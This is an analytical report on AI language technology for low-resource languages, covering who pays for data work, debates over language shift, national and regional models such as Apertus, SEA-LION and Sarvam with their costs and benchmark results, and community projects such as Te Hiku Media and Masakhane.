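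Much of this work is unpaid. Volunteers have read sentences aloud for Common Voice, a project of the non-profit Mozilla. Anyone can use the released recordings, including companies that sell speech products. Many contributors accept this because they want their language to work on a phone. But a volunteer may later pay for a product that the recordings helped to improve, without receiving any share of the revenue.

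People who are paid for data work can still earn very little. In 2023 *Time* magazine reported that workers in Kenya had earned less than two dollars an hour for labelling violent and abusive text for OpenAI. Their work helped make ChatGPT safer, but the model remained much weaker in most of the languages Kenyans speak at home. There is no good survey of pay for work on low-resource languages, so it is unclear how typical such rates are.

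Koyejo says that outsiders have a long history of taking data from communities without benefiting them, and some communities now license their data to prevent this. Davis quotes an earlier parallel from medicine, in which drug researchers studied folk remedies and developed a cancer treatment from the rosy periwinkle. The healers who had led them to the plant never received a share of the profits. A recording differs from a plant in that speakers can still use their language after a company has copied it, so the complaint is about consent and a share of the value.

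### Do English speakers owe a contribution?

The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs has argued that people who benefit from a common language without having to learn it owe a contribution to those who do learn it. In *Linguistic Justice for Europe and for the World* (2011), he welcomes English as a common language because people in different countries need one to debate shared problems and act together. But native speakers don't have to spend the time and money that everyone else does to learn it. A review in Times Higher Education reports that he suggests some form of global tax to correct this.

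An earlier article by Van Parijs, *Tackling the Anglophones’ free ride*, proposes that each group should bear a share of the cost in proportion to its benefit:

$$\frac{c_A}{b_A} = \frac{c_B}{b_B}$$

where $c$ is what a group pays and $b$ is what it gains. To see what this implies, imagine 300 million native English speakers and five million people who learn English, at a total cost of $10 billion. If the benefit is the number of new people each person can talk to, every learner gains 300 million and every native speaker gains five million. The two totals are the same, so each group should pay half. That comes to $1,000 per learner and about $17 per native speaker.

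*On the Permissibility of Free-Riding on the Global Lingua Franca* disputes the claim that English speakers free-ride unfairly. One reason to agree with the paper is that most people learn English for their own advantage and would do so even if no American benefited. Others doubt that non-native speakers are at a disadvantage. Van Parijs (2020), in *Linguistic Injustice for the Sake of Greater Social Justice*, replies that only an extreme form of the claim that they are disadvantaged is indefensible, and he doubts anyone holds it.

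The same rule can apply to language technology. A good translation tool for English and Yoruba serves speakers of both languages, so both groups should help pay for it, even though the missing data are all in Yoruba. If shares are based on how many people each group could reach, English speakers would pay half. But few of them would use the tool, so their share would be much smaller if it were based on real conversations. Companies that earn money from the tool would also owe a share.

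Van Parijs also suggested that people elsewhere could be compensated without a tax, by freely using what English speakers publish online. AI models already allow this to some extent, because they can answer in Yoruba with facts learned from English text. English speakers have in that sense contributed, though without being asked, and a company may charge for the answers.

The argument doesn't always make English speakers responsible for paying. In Peru, Spanish speakers are the ones who benefit when Quechua speakers learn Spanish, so the Peruvian state has a stronger duty to pay for Quechua technology than taxpayers in London do. The rule also provides very little for the smallest languages. If all 500 speakers of a language already know Spanish, a translator lets hardly anyone reach new people, so funding it would need another justification. Davis lists considerations including whether the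 majority once suppressed the language, whether its speakers are poorer than the majority, and whether most of them live in the majority's society.

### Is language shift itself a loss?

Scholars disagree about whether language shift should count as a cost at all. The best-known exchange began in the journal *Language*, where Hale, Krauss and colleagues (1992) published a set of essays on endangered languages. Ken Hale, who had worked on eight languages that were by then extinct, acknowledged that languages had always disappeared, often when small multilingual groups merged. He argued that modern losses were different because powerful states and cultures were overwhelming local ones, and that the world was losing intellectual variety along with the languages. Michael Krauss calculated that children were no longer learning 149 of the 187 Indigenous languages still spoken in the United States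 and Canada. He listed causes from genocide to television, which he called "cultural nerve gas", though he didn't measure television's effect.

In *Another view of endangered languages*, the phonetician Peter Ladefoged (1992) replied that other responsible linguists disagreed. He gave the example of Tanzania, where the government saw tribalism as a threat and was promoting Swahili to unite the country. He thought outsiders would be irresponsible to work against that policy. He also described a speaker of Dahalo, a small Kenyan language, whose teenage sons spoke only Swahili. The father was proud that they had been to school, and Ladefoged didn't think it was his place to say he was wrong.

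Ladefoged was right that a linguist's sadness doesn't entitle the linguist to overrule a parent. But many communities want to keep their languages. The 1992 essays describe several, including the Hualapai of Arizona, who had built a well-regarded bilingual school programme. For these communities, language shift is a loss by their own standards, whatever the language's value to science.

A community's wish to keep its language is a better reason to support the language than its value to everyone else. As Davis notes, scientific interest justifies recording a language carefully, but not necessarily the much greater cost of keeping it in daily use. Languages influence thought, but usually only slightly. In one experiment, Russian speakers were 124 milliseconds faster at telling two blues apart when Russian had different words for them. It is hard to justify a school system with an effect that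 small.

### Adapting to an economy

The linguist Salikoko Mufwene sees language shift as a way speakers adapt to changes in their economy. In *The Ecology of Language* (1998), he complains that linguists count what speakers lose and rarely ask what those speakers hoped to gain. He also rejects the idea that people abandon a language because they have lost pride in it.

Two stigmatised kinds of American speech support his argument. In *Language Endangerment*, Mufwene compares Gullah, which African Americans speak on the coast of South Carolina and Georgia, with the dialect of white residents of Ocracoke, an island in North Carolina. Wealthier people moved to both places. On Ocracoke they mixed and intermarried with local people, and the dialect is now endangered. Gullah speakers mostly lived apart from the newcomers and kept their way of speaking.

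This comparison suggests that an AI service that brings isolated people into the national economy may speed up language shift if it works only in the national language, even while it makes them better off. Excluding people from the economy would be a bad way to protect their language, even if it worked. A service that also worked in their own language would let them join the economy with less pressure to switch languages.

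People who adapt to a dominant language can lose their own without choosing to. Mufwene (2016), in *A cost-and-benefit approach to language loss*, observes that nobody plans to give up a tradition, and that people usually notice the shift when it is too late to reverse. Many intend to stay bilingual but have fewer occasions to use the older language over time. Each decision to speak Spanish at work or to a chatbot may be sensible, yet the speakers may regret the combined result. Their grandchildren don't get to choose, because they can't inherit a language their parents don't speak.

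### When is shift a free choice?

One test is whether people would still change languages if schools, clinics, courts and AI systems worked equally well in both. A Danish student who moves to London and raises her children in English passes, since she could have had all those services in Danish by staying at home. A Quechua speaker who switches to Spanish because the clinic's AI assistant works only in Spanish does not pass. Some people fall between these cases because they prefer the dominant language for its films or jobs but also never had a school in their own.

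Neither of Ladefoged's examples is clearly a free choice by this test. Kioko and Rugemalira find that Tanzania has more policies and practices hostile to local languages than Kenya does, and describe them as a "stranglehold". National unity may have been a good reason to teach everyone Swahili, but it didn't require the state to discourage other languages. It is also a weaker reason now that most Tanzanians know Swahili. The Dahalo father's sons had no secondary school that taught in Dahalo, though he may have preferred Swahili even if they had.

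No developer can build an AI assistant that works as well in a language with 30 elderly speakers as it does in Spanish, and a government isn't to blame for that. But the government can decide whether those speakers have to depend on the assistant to get medical care. The weak model is an inconvenience if the clinic keeps an interpreter available by telephone, but if the clinic dismisses the interpreter, patients have to use Spanish or go without care.

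## Do national and regional language models close the gap?

National and regional models have clearly closed the gap in only a few languages that the large developers neglect, such as Romansh in Switzerland. In Hindi and Tamil, Google's Gemma 4, which anyone can download, mostly does better than India's own models. Governments also pay for these models to gain control, privacy and trained engineers, so quality isn't the only measure of whether the money is well spent.

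A sovereign model is one that a country builds or controls for its own languages and needs, usually with public money. A regional model covers the languages of several neighbouring countries.

| Model | Builder and funding | Starting point | Main languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION v4.8 | AI Singapore, a state research programme | NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 | Seven Southeast Asian languages tested, more in training |
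| Apertus 1.5 | Two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre | From scratch | Over 1,000 in training |
| Sarvam 30B and 105B | Indian company using state-supported computing | From scratch | English and 22 Indian languages |
| Param2 | BharatGen, a public consortium led by IIT Bombay | Reportedly from scratch | English and 22 Indian languages |
| Latam-GPT | Chile's AI centre CENIA and partners, with development bank money | Meta's Llama 3.1 | Spanish and Portuguese |
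| BgGPT | INSAIT, a mostly state-funded institute in Sofia | Google's Gemma 2 | Bulgarian |
| N-ATLaS | Nigeria's government and the company Awarri | Meta's Llama 3 | Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba, Nigerian English |

India also runs Bhashini, a public service that supplies translation and speech recognition to government websites and apps through many separate models.

### From scratch, or on top of a foreign model

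A team can train a model from scratch, starting with random parameters. Or it can take an open model, whose developer has published the parameters, and continue pretraining it on local text. The second method is far cheaper. A common rule of thumb for the number of arithmetic operations in a training run is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The larger Apertus model has 70 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens, which comes to about $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations. The smaller SEA-LION model uses 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. AI Singapore continued its training on 150 billion tokens, which took about $2.7 \times 10^{21}$ operations, less than a two-thousandth as many.

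The table uses training records from *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) and *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026). A GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour. The costs assume a rental price of $3 per GPU-hour.

| Pretraining run | Tokens | GPU-hours | Cost at $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0 (8B and 70B), from scratch | 15 trillion | about 9 million | $27 million |
| Apertus 1.5 (8B and 70B), continued from 1.0 | 4 trillion and 2 trillion, including images and sound | about 2 million | $6 million |
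| SEA-LION 30B, continued from Nemotron 3 | 150 billion | 3,700 | $11,000 |
| SEA-LION 120B, continued from Nemotron 3 | 33.5 billion | 6,000 | $18,000 |

These sums leave out salaries, data, failed experiments and the later training that teaches a model to answer users. The SEA-LION figures also leave out what NVIDIA spent on the original model.

Developers can get much better results by adapting a free existing model than by training one from scratch. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) compares the two methods using a small model design. The version trained from scratch on 120 billion Portuguese tokens scored 11.7 on a Portuguese benchmark. Another version started from TinyLlama, a mostly English model already trained on a trillion tokens, and scored 27.1 after further training in Portuguese.

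But a team that builds on a foreign model also inherits its tokenizer. AI Singapore kept NVIDIA's, which needs about five times as many tokens for Khmer, Lao and Tamil as the previous SEA-LION tokenizer. The extra tokens make the model more expensive to use in these languages, and *SEA-LION-v4.8* suggests that they also limit how much the model learns from the same text.

One remedy is to add tokens for the new language. Tamil-LLaMA, for instance, added 16,000 Tamil tokens to Llama 2, according to *Agaram 2.5B* (2026). The model then needs data to learn what the new tokens mean. *Merge-Based Vocabulary Extension Stalls at the Pre-Tokenizer* (2026) describes an experiment that continued training a Llama model and a Qwen model on one gigabyte of Nepali text and one of English. Adding Nepali tokens reduced the number of tokens in the training text by between a third and a half, but both models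 predicted unseen Nepali text best when trained without them. The result might reverse with much more Nepali text, but few small languages have more text than the experiment used.

The extra training can also make models forget what they knew before. Developers usually prevent this by mixing in some of the original training data, which the base model's owner may not have released. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) traces much of the forgetting to the parameters that score tokens absent from the new text. Changing one training setting for those parameters removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in the seven configurations where training was stable. This would help small teams most, since they rarely have the original data.

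### Do they beat general models in their own languages?

Apertus has the clearest success, in Romansh. Romansh, the main language of roughly 40,000 people in Switzerland, has five regional written forms and a common standard, Rumantsch Grischun. The developers trained version 1.5 specifically to translate into these forms. The table gives automatic translation scores (higher is better) for the 8-billion-parameter Apertus models and for Gemma 4 31B, which is about four times as large. The first three rows are translations from German, and the others are from English.

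| Translation into | Apertus 1.0 | Apertus 1.5 | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rumantsch Grischun | 56.0 | 65.7 | 49.3 |
| Sursilvan (regional Romansh) | 51.4 | 62.2 | 45.5 |
| Vallader (regional Romansh) | 47.7 | 60.1 | 39.5 |
| Hindi | 49.8 | 51.2 | 53.9 |
| Swahili (Tanzania) | 53.2 | 47.5 | 61.8 |
| Serbian (Cyrillic) | 54.9 | 8.2 | 59.3 |

The collapse in Serbian may have happened because the new version answers in the Latin alphabet, which Serbian also uses. Either way, the project improved greatly in Romansh but got worse in several languages that nobody had given special attention.

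In a blind comparison, bilingual raters scored Apertus 1.5's translations 77 out of 100 for Sursilvan, a variety of Romansh. Two other open European models scored below 4. Apertus scored 34 and 28 for the Swiss German of Bern and St. Gallen, although Swiss German has about a hundred times as many speakers as Romansh.

These tests weren't fully independent, because a researcher who helped create the Romansh benchmark also worked on Apertus, and the raters came from the developers and their professional network. Xu and colleagues also left the leading commercial models out of these comparisons. Still, the lead over Gemma is large, and Romansh speakers gain a usable translator. They shouldn't rely on it for facts, though, because the 8B model gave wrong answers to 71.5% of the short factual questions in one test.

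The evidence for SEA-LION comes from SEA-HELM, a test that AI Singapore designed itself with help from native speakers. The 120B model averaged 63.4, compared with 49.3 for the NVIDIA model it started from. Its score rose from 5.0 to 31.4 in Burmese and from 21.8 to 56.4 in Tamil, but only from 70.8 to 73.1 in Indonesian, which was already strong. *SEA-LION-v4.8* compares the new models only with NVIDIA's, which were very weak in Burmese and Tamil. The gains show that the extra training worked, but not whether a Burmese speaker would do better with Gemma or a commercial chatbot.

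Thailand's ThaiLLM is Alibaba's Qwen3 with further training on 64 billion tokens of Thai. According to *Typhoon-S* (2026), a version tuned to answer users beat a Qwen3 model of the same size on tasks originally written in Thai, but the developers ran this comparison themselves.

The evidence from India is better because outsiders have tested Sarvam's models. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026), by NVIDIA and the Indian research group AI4Bharat, compares ten open models on Indian-language tests. The first row below shows how many parameters each model uses per token, which largely determines the cost of running it.

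| | Sarvam 105B | Gemma 4 31B | Sarvam 30B | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters used per token | 10.3 billion | 31 billion | 2.4 billion | 3.8 billion |
| Indian exam questions | 84.4 | 87.6 | 74.7 | 85.6 |
| Facts about India, asked in Indian languages | 51.2 | 61.8 | 36.6 | 57.6 |
| Following instructions exactly | 82.9 | 85.0 | 45.5 | 83.3 |
| Translation from English, test 1 | 47.1 | 49.7 | 17.2 | 48.7 |
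| Translation from English, test 2 | 81.5 | 58.7 | 2.8 | 52.5 |
| Usefulness in chat | 83.0 | 77.6 | 63.1 | 72.1 |

Sarvam's large model is competitive. It is well ahead on one of the two translation tests and in chat, and it uses a third as many parameters per token as Gemma 4 31B. The smaller Sarvam model does much worse than a Gemma model that costs only a little more to run, though its translation scores are so low that formatting failures may partly explain them. The paper concludes that Indian-language models don't consistently outperform general ones.

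There are reasons to treat these scores with caution. NVIDIA develops competing models, and a Google model graded the chat answers. Many of the other tests in the suite are machine translations, and native speakers who reviewed a sample that had passed the automatic checks judged only 73% of the items valid.

But a separate test gave a similar result. For *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2*, Jain, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 3,471 questions about Indian history, law, culture and other subjects from textbooks and reference works. Gemma 4 31B scored higher than Sarvam 30B in every Indian language where they tested both. Across all the questions, Gemma answered about 67% correctly in Hindi and Sarvam 39%. In Tamil the figures were 57% and 33%. Another Gemma model graded the answers, which might have helped Gemma, but simple text matching produced nearly the same ranking of models on the English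 version.

*Inspect India Evals* (2026), a set of tests from India's IT ministry, gives a more favourable result. Sarvam-M, an earlier model, beat larger general models on knowledge of Indian culture. However, the ministry supports Sarvam and tested only five open models, all fairly small.

The other Indian projects often have no public results to compare. Agarwal and Jain (2026), who work for India's identity authority, looked for public results from the 12 organisations that the government's IndiaAI Mission supports. They report in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* that only Sarvam published results across several areas of ability. Some of the others may have good models that they haven't tested publicly. Agarwal and Jain also found that no single Indian-language benchmark is in general use, so the funder can't easily tell which of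 its projects is doing best.

BgGPT faces stronger competition than it did when INSAIT released it in 2024. *Language Equality has a Price* reports that two commercial systems outscored every open model tested in all 24 official EU languages, including Bulgarian. BgGPT's base, Gemma 2, is two generations old. Latam-GPT has even less room to improve on general models in Spanish, because Anthropic's best model already does almost as well on exams in Spanish as in English. Latam-GPT's developers could add more by covering local facts and Indigenous languages. N-ATLaS is in a similar position in Yoruba, where commercial models have improved very quickly since 2025, although their speech and writing are still weaker than their exam scores suggest.

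### Does anyone use them?

Little evidence has been published on how much any of these models is used. Fifteen organisations tested Apertus 1.5 a month before its release, and at least five outside companies now host it, but Xu and colleagues give no user numbers. The Indonesian companies GoTo and Indosat built their Sahabat-AI models on an earlier version of SEA-LION, so some Indonesians may use SEA-LION without knowing its name. Bhashini has been used very visibly, for example to translate a speech by Prime Minister Narendra Modi from Hindi into Tamil as he gave it in December 2023. Sarvam announced a platform for banks, government bodies and startups in July 2026, according to *Sarvam AI Launches Platform for India-Centric AI Models* (2026), but the announcement doesn't show how many customers signed up.

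The Bulgarian model BgGPT has a public chatbot. For *Multilingualism and AI*, Tsvetkova and Stoicheva interviewed ten Bulgarian educators and researchers in 2025 about how they use BgGPT and other AI tools. They also describe an earlier comparison in which BgGPT was as useful as ChatGPT for preparing computing lessons. The comparison suggests that teachers can use BgGPT, but interviews with people who volunteered to talk about AI are weak evidence of how many teachers do.

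A model with a good language score may still not attract the public, because people choose an assistant for everything it can do. Apertus 1.5 can reason step by step or use software tools, but not both together, and its developers say they didn't design this release to work as an agent. Free commercial chatbots don't have this limit. A government can overcome some of this disadvantage by offering services that others can't. South Korea has promised a free homegrown chatbot with public services that foreign platforms lack, according to The Express Tribune's *South Korea promises free homegrown AI chatbot this year* (2026).

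A small Namibian project has clearer evidence of ordinary use than some national models do. Ongiini is a WhatsApp assistant for speakers of Oshiwambo, a group of closely related varieties that about half of Namibian households speak. Google Translate, DeepL and Microsoft Translator don't offer any of these varieties. *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (Küpers, 2026) describes plans for a 600-item translation test, with 30% of the items adapted from questions people sent to the assistant. There are no scores yet, so nobody knows how good the assistant's Oshiwambo is, but the questions show that people will try a service in a language the large companies have left out.

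### How independent are they?

Agarwal and Jain sort Indian models into three tiers. A model is fully indigenous if an Indian organisation trains it from scratch, on computers in India or under Indian control, with a significant share of Indian data. The second tier covers Indian-led work with foreign components, such as a foreign cloud service. The third covers foreign models adapted for India. By this standard, Sarvam's two models are fully indigenous, though Sarvam still depended on a foreign supplier, since it trained them on H100 chips designed by the American company NVIDIA.

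Apertus is the most independent model in the table. Its developers trained it on a public supercomputer in Switzerland and published the parameters, code and list of training data, so another team could check or repeat the work. However, the supercomputer also uses NVIDIA chips, and the model's responses sometimes name another company as its creator, especially in lower-resource languages. Xu and colleagues suspect that this comes from AI-written text on the web or from training examples that other models produced.

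SEA-LION depends on NVIDIA at nearly every step. NVIDIA supplied the base models, the chips and the training software. In the last stage of training, each SEA-LION model generated answers and learned to match a much larger NVIDIA model's predictions for each token. AI Singapore then merged the result with another NVIDIA model. A country can build a useful model this way, but it learns less about how to build one without NVIDIA.

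Training data can create a less obvious dependence. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat have released about 2.8 trillion tokens of text in 22 Indian languages, all translated from English, mostly by Gemma 4. An Indian team could train a model from scratch on this text, using Indian computers, and the model's knowledge would still come largely from English web pages translated by a Google model. Researchers got better test results when they combined the data with natural Indian-language text, but the translations can't supply information that the English pages lack.

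A country that relies on foreign models, chips or cloud services faces a different risk with each. No one can take back an open model that a government has already downloaded, though the licence may limit how it can be used. Chips keep working if a supplier stops selling, but the country can't replace them or add more. A foreign cloud service can cut off a customer overnight. A ministry that mainly fears losing access would therefore gain more from running an existing open model on its own computers than from training a new model on a foreign cloud.

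### What governments get for the money

Privacy is often the first argument for sovereign models, but it is a better argument for local computers than for a national model. Pakistan's government presents its Urdu model, Buraq, as a way to keep data in the country, according to The Express Tribune's *'Urdu AI model Buraq to keep data at home'* (2026). A hospital has good reason not to send patients' records abroad, and it can avoid doing so by running any open model, including an American or Chinese one, on its own machines. A compressed version of the larger Apertus fits on a single chip with 96 gigabytes of memory, and similar compression works for other open models.

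A company can change or withdraw a commercial chatbot at any time, and even open models usually come without their training data. Apertus gives public bodies more control, because they can see its training data and the principles its developers trained it to follow, and can retrain it if they disagree with those choices. This control matters most in courts, tax offices and other places where officials have to explain their decisions.

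Good evidence supports the argument from local knowledge. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) separates regional facts that are widely documented from those found mainly in local sources. Four leading commercial models scored 14.5 points lower on facts found mainly in local sources, and the drop for open models was almost as large. Asking in the local language seems to help. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) tested about 80 models and found that they were generally more proficient in English, but had better access to local knowledge in the local language after adjusting for their weaker command of it. More local text should therefore help in two ways, by adding facts and by improving the model's command of the language in which it can best access them.

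Governments can obtain text that foreign developers can't easily get. Norway pays for the use of copyrighted newspaper articles, and its National Library has used them to train free models in both written standards of Norwegian (Urke, 2026, *Norge betaler for språkmodeller trent på aviser*). Governments can also favour a variety of a language that others neglect. Portugal's open model Amália is built for European Portuguese (Jungco, 2026, *Portugal Launches ‘Amália,’ an Open-Source AI Model Built for European Portuguese*). Portugal has about ten million people, and their Portuguese differs from that of some 200 million Brazilians.

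Building a model also trains engineers, who can then judge foreign products, adapt them and negotiate with their makers. This benefit is plausible but hard to measure, and it shrinks more than the others when a team only fine-tunes a finished foreign model.

The main argument against these projects is that general models soon catch up. Anthropic's models, for example, nearly closed the gap between their English and Yoruba exam scores in about a year and a half. On *INCLUDE-2.0*, all four commercial models beat every open one, and the best open model was 12.4 points behind the leader. A national model can therefore be out of date within a year of its launch. AI Singapore has responded by repeatedly changing the model it builds on. It trained the first SEA-LION from scratch in 2023 and later built on Llama. *OpenSeal* (2026) describes versions built on Gemma and Qwen. The latest move was to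 Nemotron.

This objection is strong against training from scratch but much weaker against further training. If the computing for a new SEA-LION model costs less than a used car, as it roughly did for the 120B model, the arrival of a better base model next year matters little. AI Singapore can reuse its text, examples and SEA-HELM with the new base model.

Because those parts can be reused, governments might achieve more by spending some money on data. Suppose that an hour of recorded and transcribed speech costs $100. The $27 million of computing for Apertus 1.0 would then pay for 1,000 hours in each of 270 languages. Recordings don't become obsolete when a new model appears, and developers can train every later model on them. But foreign companies can train models on them too, unless the speakers restrict their use, and a country with data but no model still has no control over the product.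 A government could reasonably fund data and tests in many languages, along with cheap further training of whichever open model is best at the time. Training from scratch makes most sense for a country, or a group of countries, that needs a model whose data it can fully inspect.

### When the state's model speaks only the national language

A sovereign model can increase the pressure on minority languages, because most people who give up their language switch to a national one. In Pakistan, for example, fewer than one in ten people speak Urdu as their first language, while more than a third speak Punjabi, which has little place in schools or government. If Buraq works well in public offices but only in Urdu, Punjabi and Sindhi speakers will have one more reason to use Urdu.

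Regional models can have the same bias toward dominant languages in their training data. For SEA-LION's smaller model, AI Singapore gave a set of Indonesian training examples a sampling weight of 10, but gave the Javanese and Sundanese sentence pairs weights of only 0.25 each, although tens of millions of people speak Javanese. The SEA-HELM benchmark doesn't test either of those two languages, so getting better at Indonesian raises the model's published score even if it gets worse at Javanese.

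India's programmes cover more languages than most. BharatGen's Param2 supports English and all 22 languages listed in the constitution, which are the mother tongues of about 97% of Indians. That figure overstates the coverage, because the census counts Bhojpuri, with about 50 million speakers, as Hindi. Bhili, with more than ten million speakers, isn't among the 22. In November, IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) announced the release of the IndiaAI Mission's newest model, which covers only English and ten Indian languages, according to Faisal's *India Unveils Chariot-1, Its First Homegrown Foundation Models for 11 Languages* (2026). In Bulgaria, 8.7% of people speak Turkish as their first language and 3.9% speak Romani. General models handle Turkish well, but neither they nor BgGPT helps Romani speakers much.

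No one has measured whether a sovereign model changes which language people use. The model alone may add little, since commercial chatbots already work well in Indonesian and Hindi. The larger risk comes from how governments use it. A ministry that has paid for a national model will want it in schools, clinics and tax offices, where people have little choice of language. In Nigeria, N-ATLaS could help Yoruba, Hausa and Igbo compete with English in these places, but it could also make all three more useful than the country's roughly 500 other languages.

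Apertus shows that a state can include a small language such as Romansh in a model if it decides to. But Romansh had an unusual advantage because it is a national language with its own schools, broadcaster and language organisation. The broadcaster and the organisation supported one of the researchers on the translation work. Romani in Bulgaria and Bhili in India have much less institutional support, so someone would first have to pay their speakers to record, write and check the material a model needs.

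## What can communities, companies and international bodies do?

Communities can build good language technology from their own recordings, as a Māori radio station in New Zealand has done for speech recognition. Companies have covered far more languages, but the quality varies widely and their figures sometimes come from poor tests. The main international commitments are voluntary. So far, nobody has shown that any of these efforts led more parents to pass on their language.

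### A radio station builds its own speech recognition

Te Hiku Media is a charitable media organisation that belongs to five iwi (tribes) in the far north of New Zealand. Since the 1990s its radio station has broadcast interviews with elders who grew up speaking Māori, so that listeners could learn from how they spoke. Its digitised archive covers more than 30 years and holds about 1,000 hours of speech, according to The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future*. Staff needed transcripts to make the archive easier to use, and wanted software to help produce them faster.

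Te Hiku first explained the project to elders and asked them to read phrases aloud. It then ran a public campaign in which more than 2,500 people signed up within ten days and read over 200,000 phrases, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*. *Fit for our purpose, not yours*, by Duncan, Leoni and colleagues, reports that Te Hiku trained its first model on nearly 400 hours of labelled speech from the campaign. A later model handles both Māori and New Zealand English, because speakers often mix the two. It has 120 million parameters, less than a tenth as many as the largest version of OpenAI's Whisper.

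NVIDIA, which supplied software for the project, reports 92% accuracy for Māori and 82% for mixed Māori and English speech. If these figures are shares of words and errors fall at random, 57% of ten-word Māori sentences contain at least one error, as do 86% of mixed ones. This accuracy is good enough for searching an archive or giving a transcriber a first draft, but a fluent speaker still has to check a transcript before anyone learns from it. The 92% figure dates from 2024 or earlier, and newer general systems may now be as accurate.

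Te Hiku also had to build its own test. Duncan and colleagues assessed the Māori part of two widely used benchmarks, FLORES-101 and FLEURS, as they would assess a student's work. They found beginners' grammar mistakes, misplaced accents and a word for "heavy" traffic that means physically or emotionally heavy. FLEURS seemed to have only four Māori speakers, two of whom pronounced the language poorly. Some recordings also didn't match the written sentences, so a system that transcribed them accurately would lose points.

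Te Hiku's replacement test has about ten hours of speech. The most important part comes from four native speakers born before 1930, who learned Māori in homes with little English influence. Other parts cover younger speakers, New Zealand English and code-switching. A high score means a system works well for the people Te Hiku wants to serve. However, an organisation that writes its own test can unintentionally favour its own model.

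### Why Te Hiku keeps control of its data

Te Hiku has refused to give its recordings to outside companies. From the late 19th century, New Zealand's authorities tried to replace Māori with English. Te Hiku's leaders object to foreign companies now selling the language back to the grandchildren of people punished for speaking it. They also want Māori people to get the jobs and income that the technology creates. *Sovereignty for Under-Resourced Languages* (Mahelona, 2022) lists creating opportunities for Indigenous people among the aims of digital sovereignty.

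Another reason is quality. Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, told Scoop (2024) that the global companies set a low standard for Māori pronunciation and build their tools without proficient speakers. Poor pronunciation does more damage in Māori than in Spanish, because many users are learners who may copy it.

Te Hiku Media's licence is named after *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. Contributors keep ownership of their recordings, and Te Hiku may use them only for the benefit of Māori. The licence prohibits uses such as surveillance and discrimination. Under one version of the *Kaitiakitanga License*, whoever submits data remains its guardian and may share it as Māori custom allows. Other organisations have agreed to similar terms. When RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, shared old recordings with Te Hiku, the conditions prohibited making money from access to them or reusing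 them for any other purpose, according to RNZ's *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024).

A licence can control access to an archive, but it can't remove material in a language from the web. Chandran (2023) reported in *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* that Whisper's training data included 1,381 hours of Māori. That is more than three times what Te Hiku used for its first model. In *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*, Willison (2023) quotes Te Hiku asking in response who had given OpenAI the right to make something new from Indigenous data and release it. Copyright law may give broadcasters some protection, but it covers particular recordings, and a language itself has no legal owner.

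Refusing to share recordings may also mean that Māori speakers who prefer a general chatbot get worse answers, because the best recordings aren't in its training data. For Te Hiku, refusing is probably still worthwhile, since nearly all Māori speakers also know English and the community now has its own tools. A community with no tools and many people who speak only its language would lose more by refusing.

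Few communities could copy the project as it stands. New Zealand's government awarded Te Hiku 13 million New Zealand dollars over seven years, according to Scoop's *Te Hiku Media Launch 'Rongo' To Support The Correct Pronunciation*. Part of the plan is to let smaller Indigenous communities build their own tools on the same platform. Some tasks also need less data than before. Telkom University's *Māori Text to Speech Model Spurns Big Tech's Values* (2026) describes how the researchers Keegan and Eng built an effective synthetic Māori voice from under eight hours of good recordings. The software runs on an ordinary computer without an internet connection, so nobody has to send recordings to a company.

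### Masakhane and African speech data

Masakhane, a network of African language researchers that began in 2019, relies on volunteers in many countries. In the AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026), the Masakhane African Languages Hub says the network started because others doubted African languages were worth the work. In the network's first large project, people without formal training in AI collected translations, trained models and judged the output alongside specialists. They published benchmarks for more than 30 African languages in 2020, with human ratings for about a third of them. Members have since helped build several tests that researchers use to compare models in African languages.

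The network has been very good at producing data, tests and trained researchers. There is much less public evidence of products that ordinary people use, partly because a volunteer network isn't set up to run a service with millions of customers.

Funders have since paid for much larger collections. African Next Voices, which the Gates Foundation supported with $2.2 million, recorded about 9,000 hours of everyday speech in 18 languages of Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. That is roughly $240 an hour, or an average of 500 hours and $120,000 per language, which is cheap for a language with millions of speakers.

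Open data are also free for the richest companies to use. Digital Watch's *New Data Governance Models for African NLP Ecosystems* describes a session where African researchers warned that licences with no conditions may enable extraction. Melissa Omino distinguished the people who keep a language alive from those who make a dataset of it, and argued that the first group should own the data, not just consent to its use. She presented a new licence, Nwulite Obodo, which gives users in developing countries easier terms and expects others to give something back. Local developers can still build on the data, which avoids the main drawback of Te Hiku's approach. But enforcing the terms depends on detecting breaches, and people can rarely tell from a company's model what data it was trained on.

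### Are languages material to collect?

Steven Bird, a linguist and computer scientist who works with Aboriginal communities in northern Australia, made the best-known criticism of this field in *Decolonising Speech and Language Technology* (2020). He argued that technologists treat Indigenous languages as data they are free to take. In his account, they arrive with a method that needs recordings, describe the community as lacking data, and leave with the material. He argued that treating a language as a commodity can push aside the people whose authority over local knowledge keeps it in use, and so repeat one of the causes of language loss.

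Asking permission addresses only part of this, because Bird also questions whether the technology meets a need. Many people in small communities speak the local language with each other and a wider one, such as English or a creole, with outsiders. They may not want to discuss a tax form with a machine in the local language. Stanford HAI's *How Can AI Support Language Digitization and Digital Inclusion?* acknowledges that some may not want their language written down at all.

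Speakers can choose the goals, collect the data and build the models themselves, as Te Hiku and Masakhane show. *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (2024) takes a more moderate position. It accepts that better access to AI requires more data, but stresses consent and cultural safety in how people collect it. Manuel Mager and colleagues interviewed teachers, activists and community leaders about machine translation of Indigenous languages, and concluded in 2023 that good research required the involvement of native speakers.

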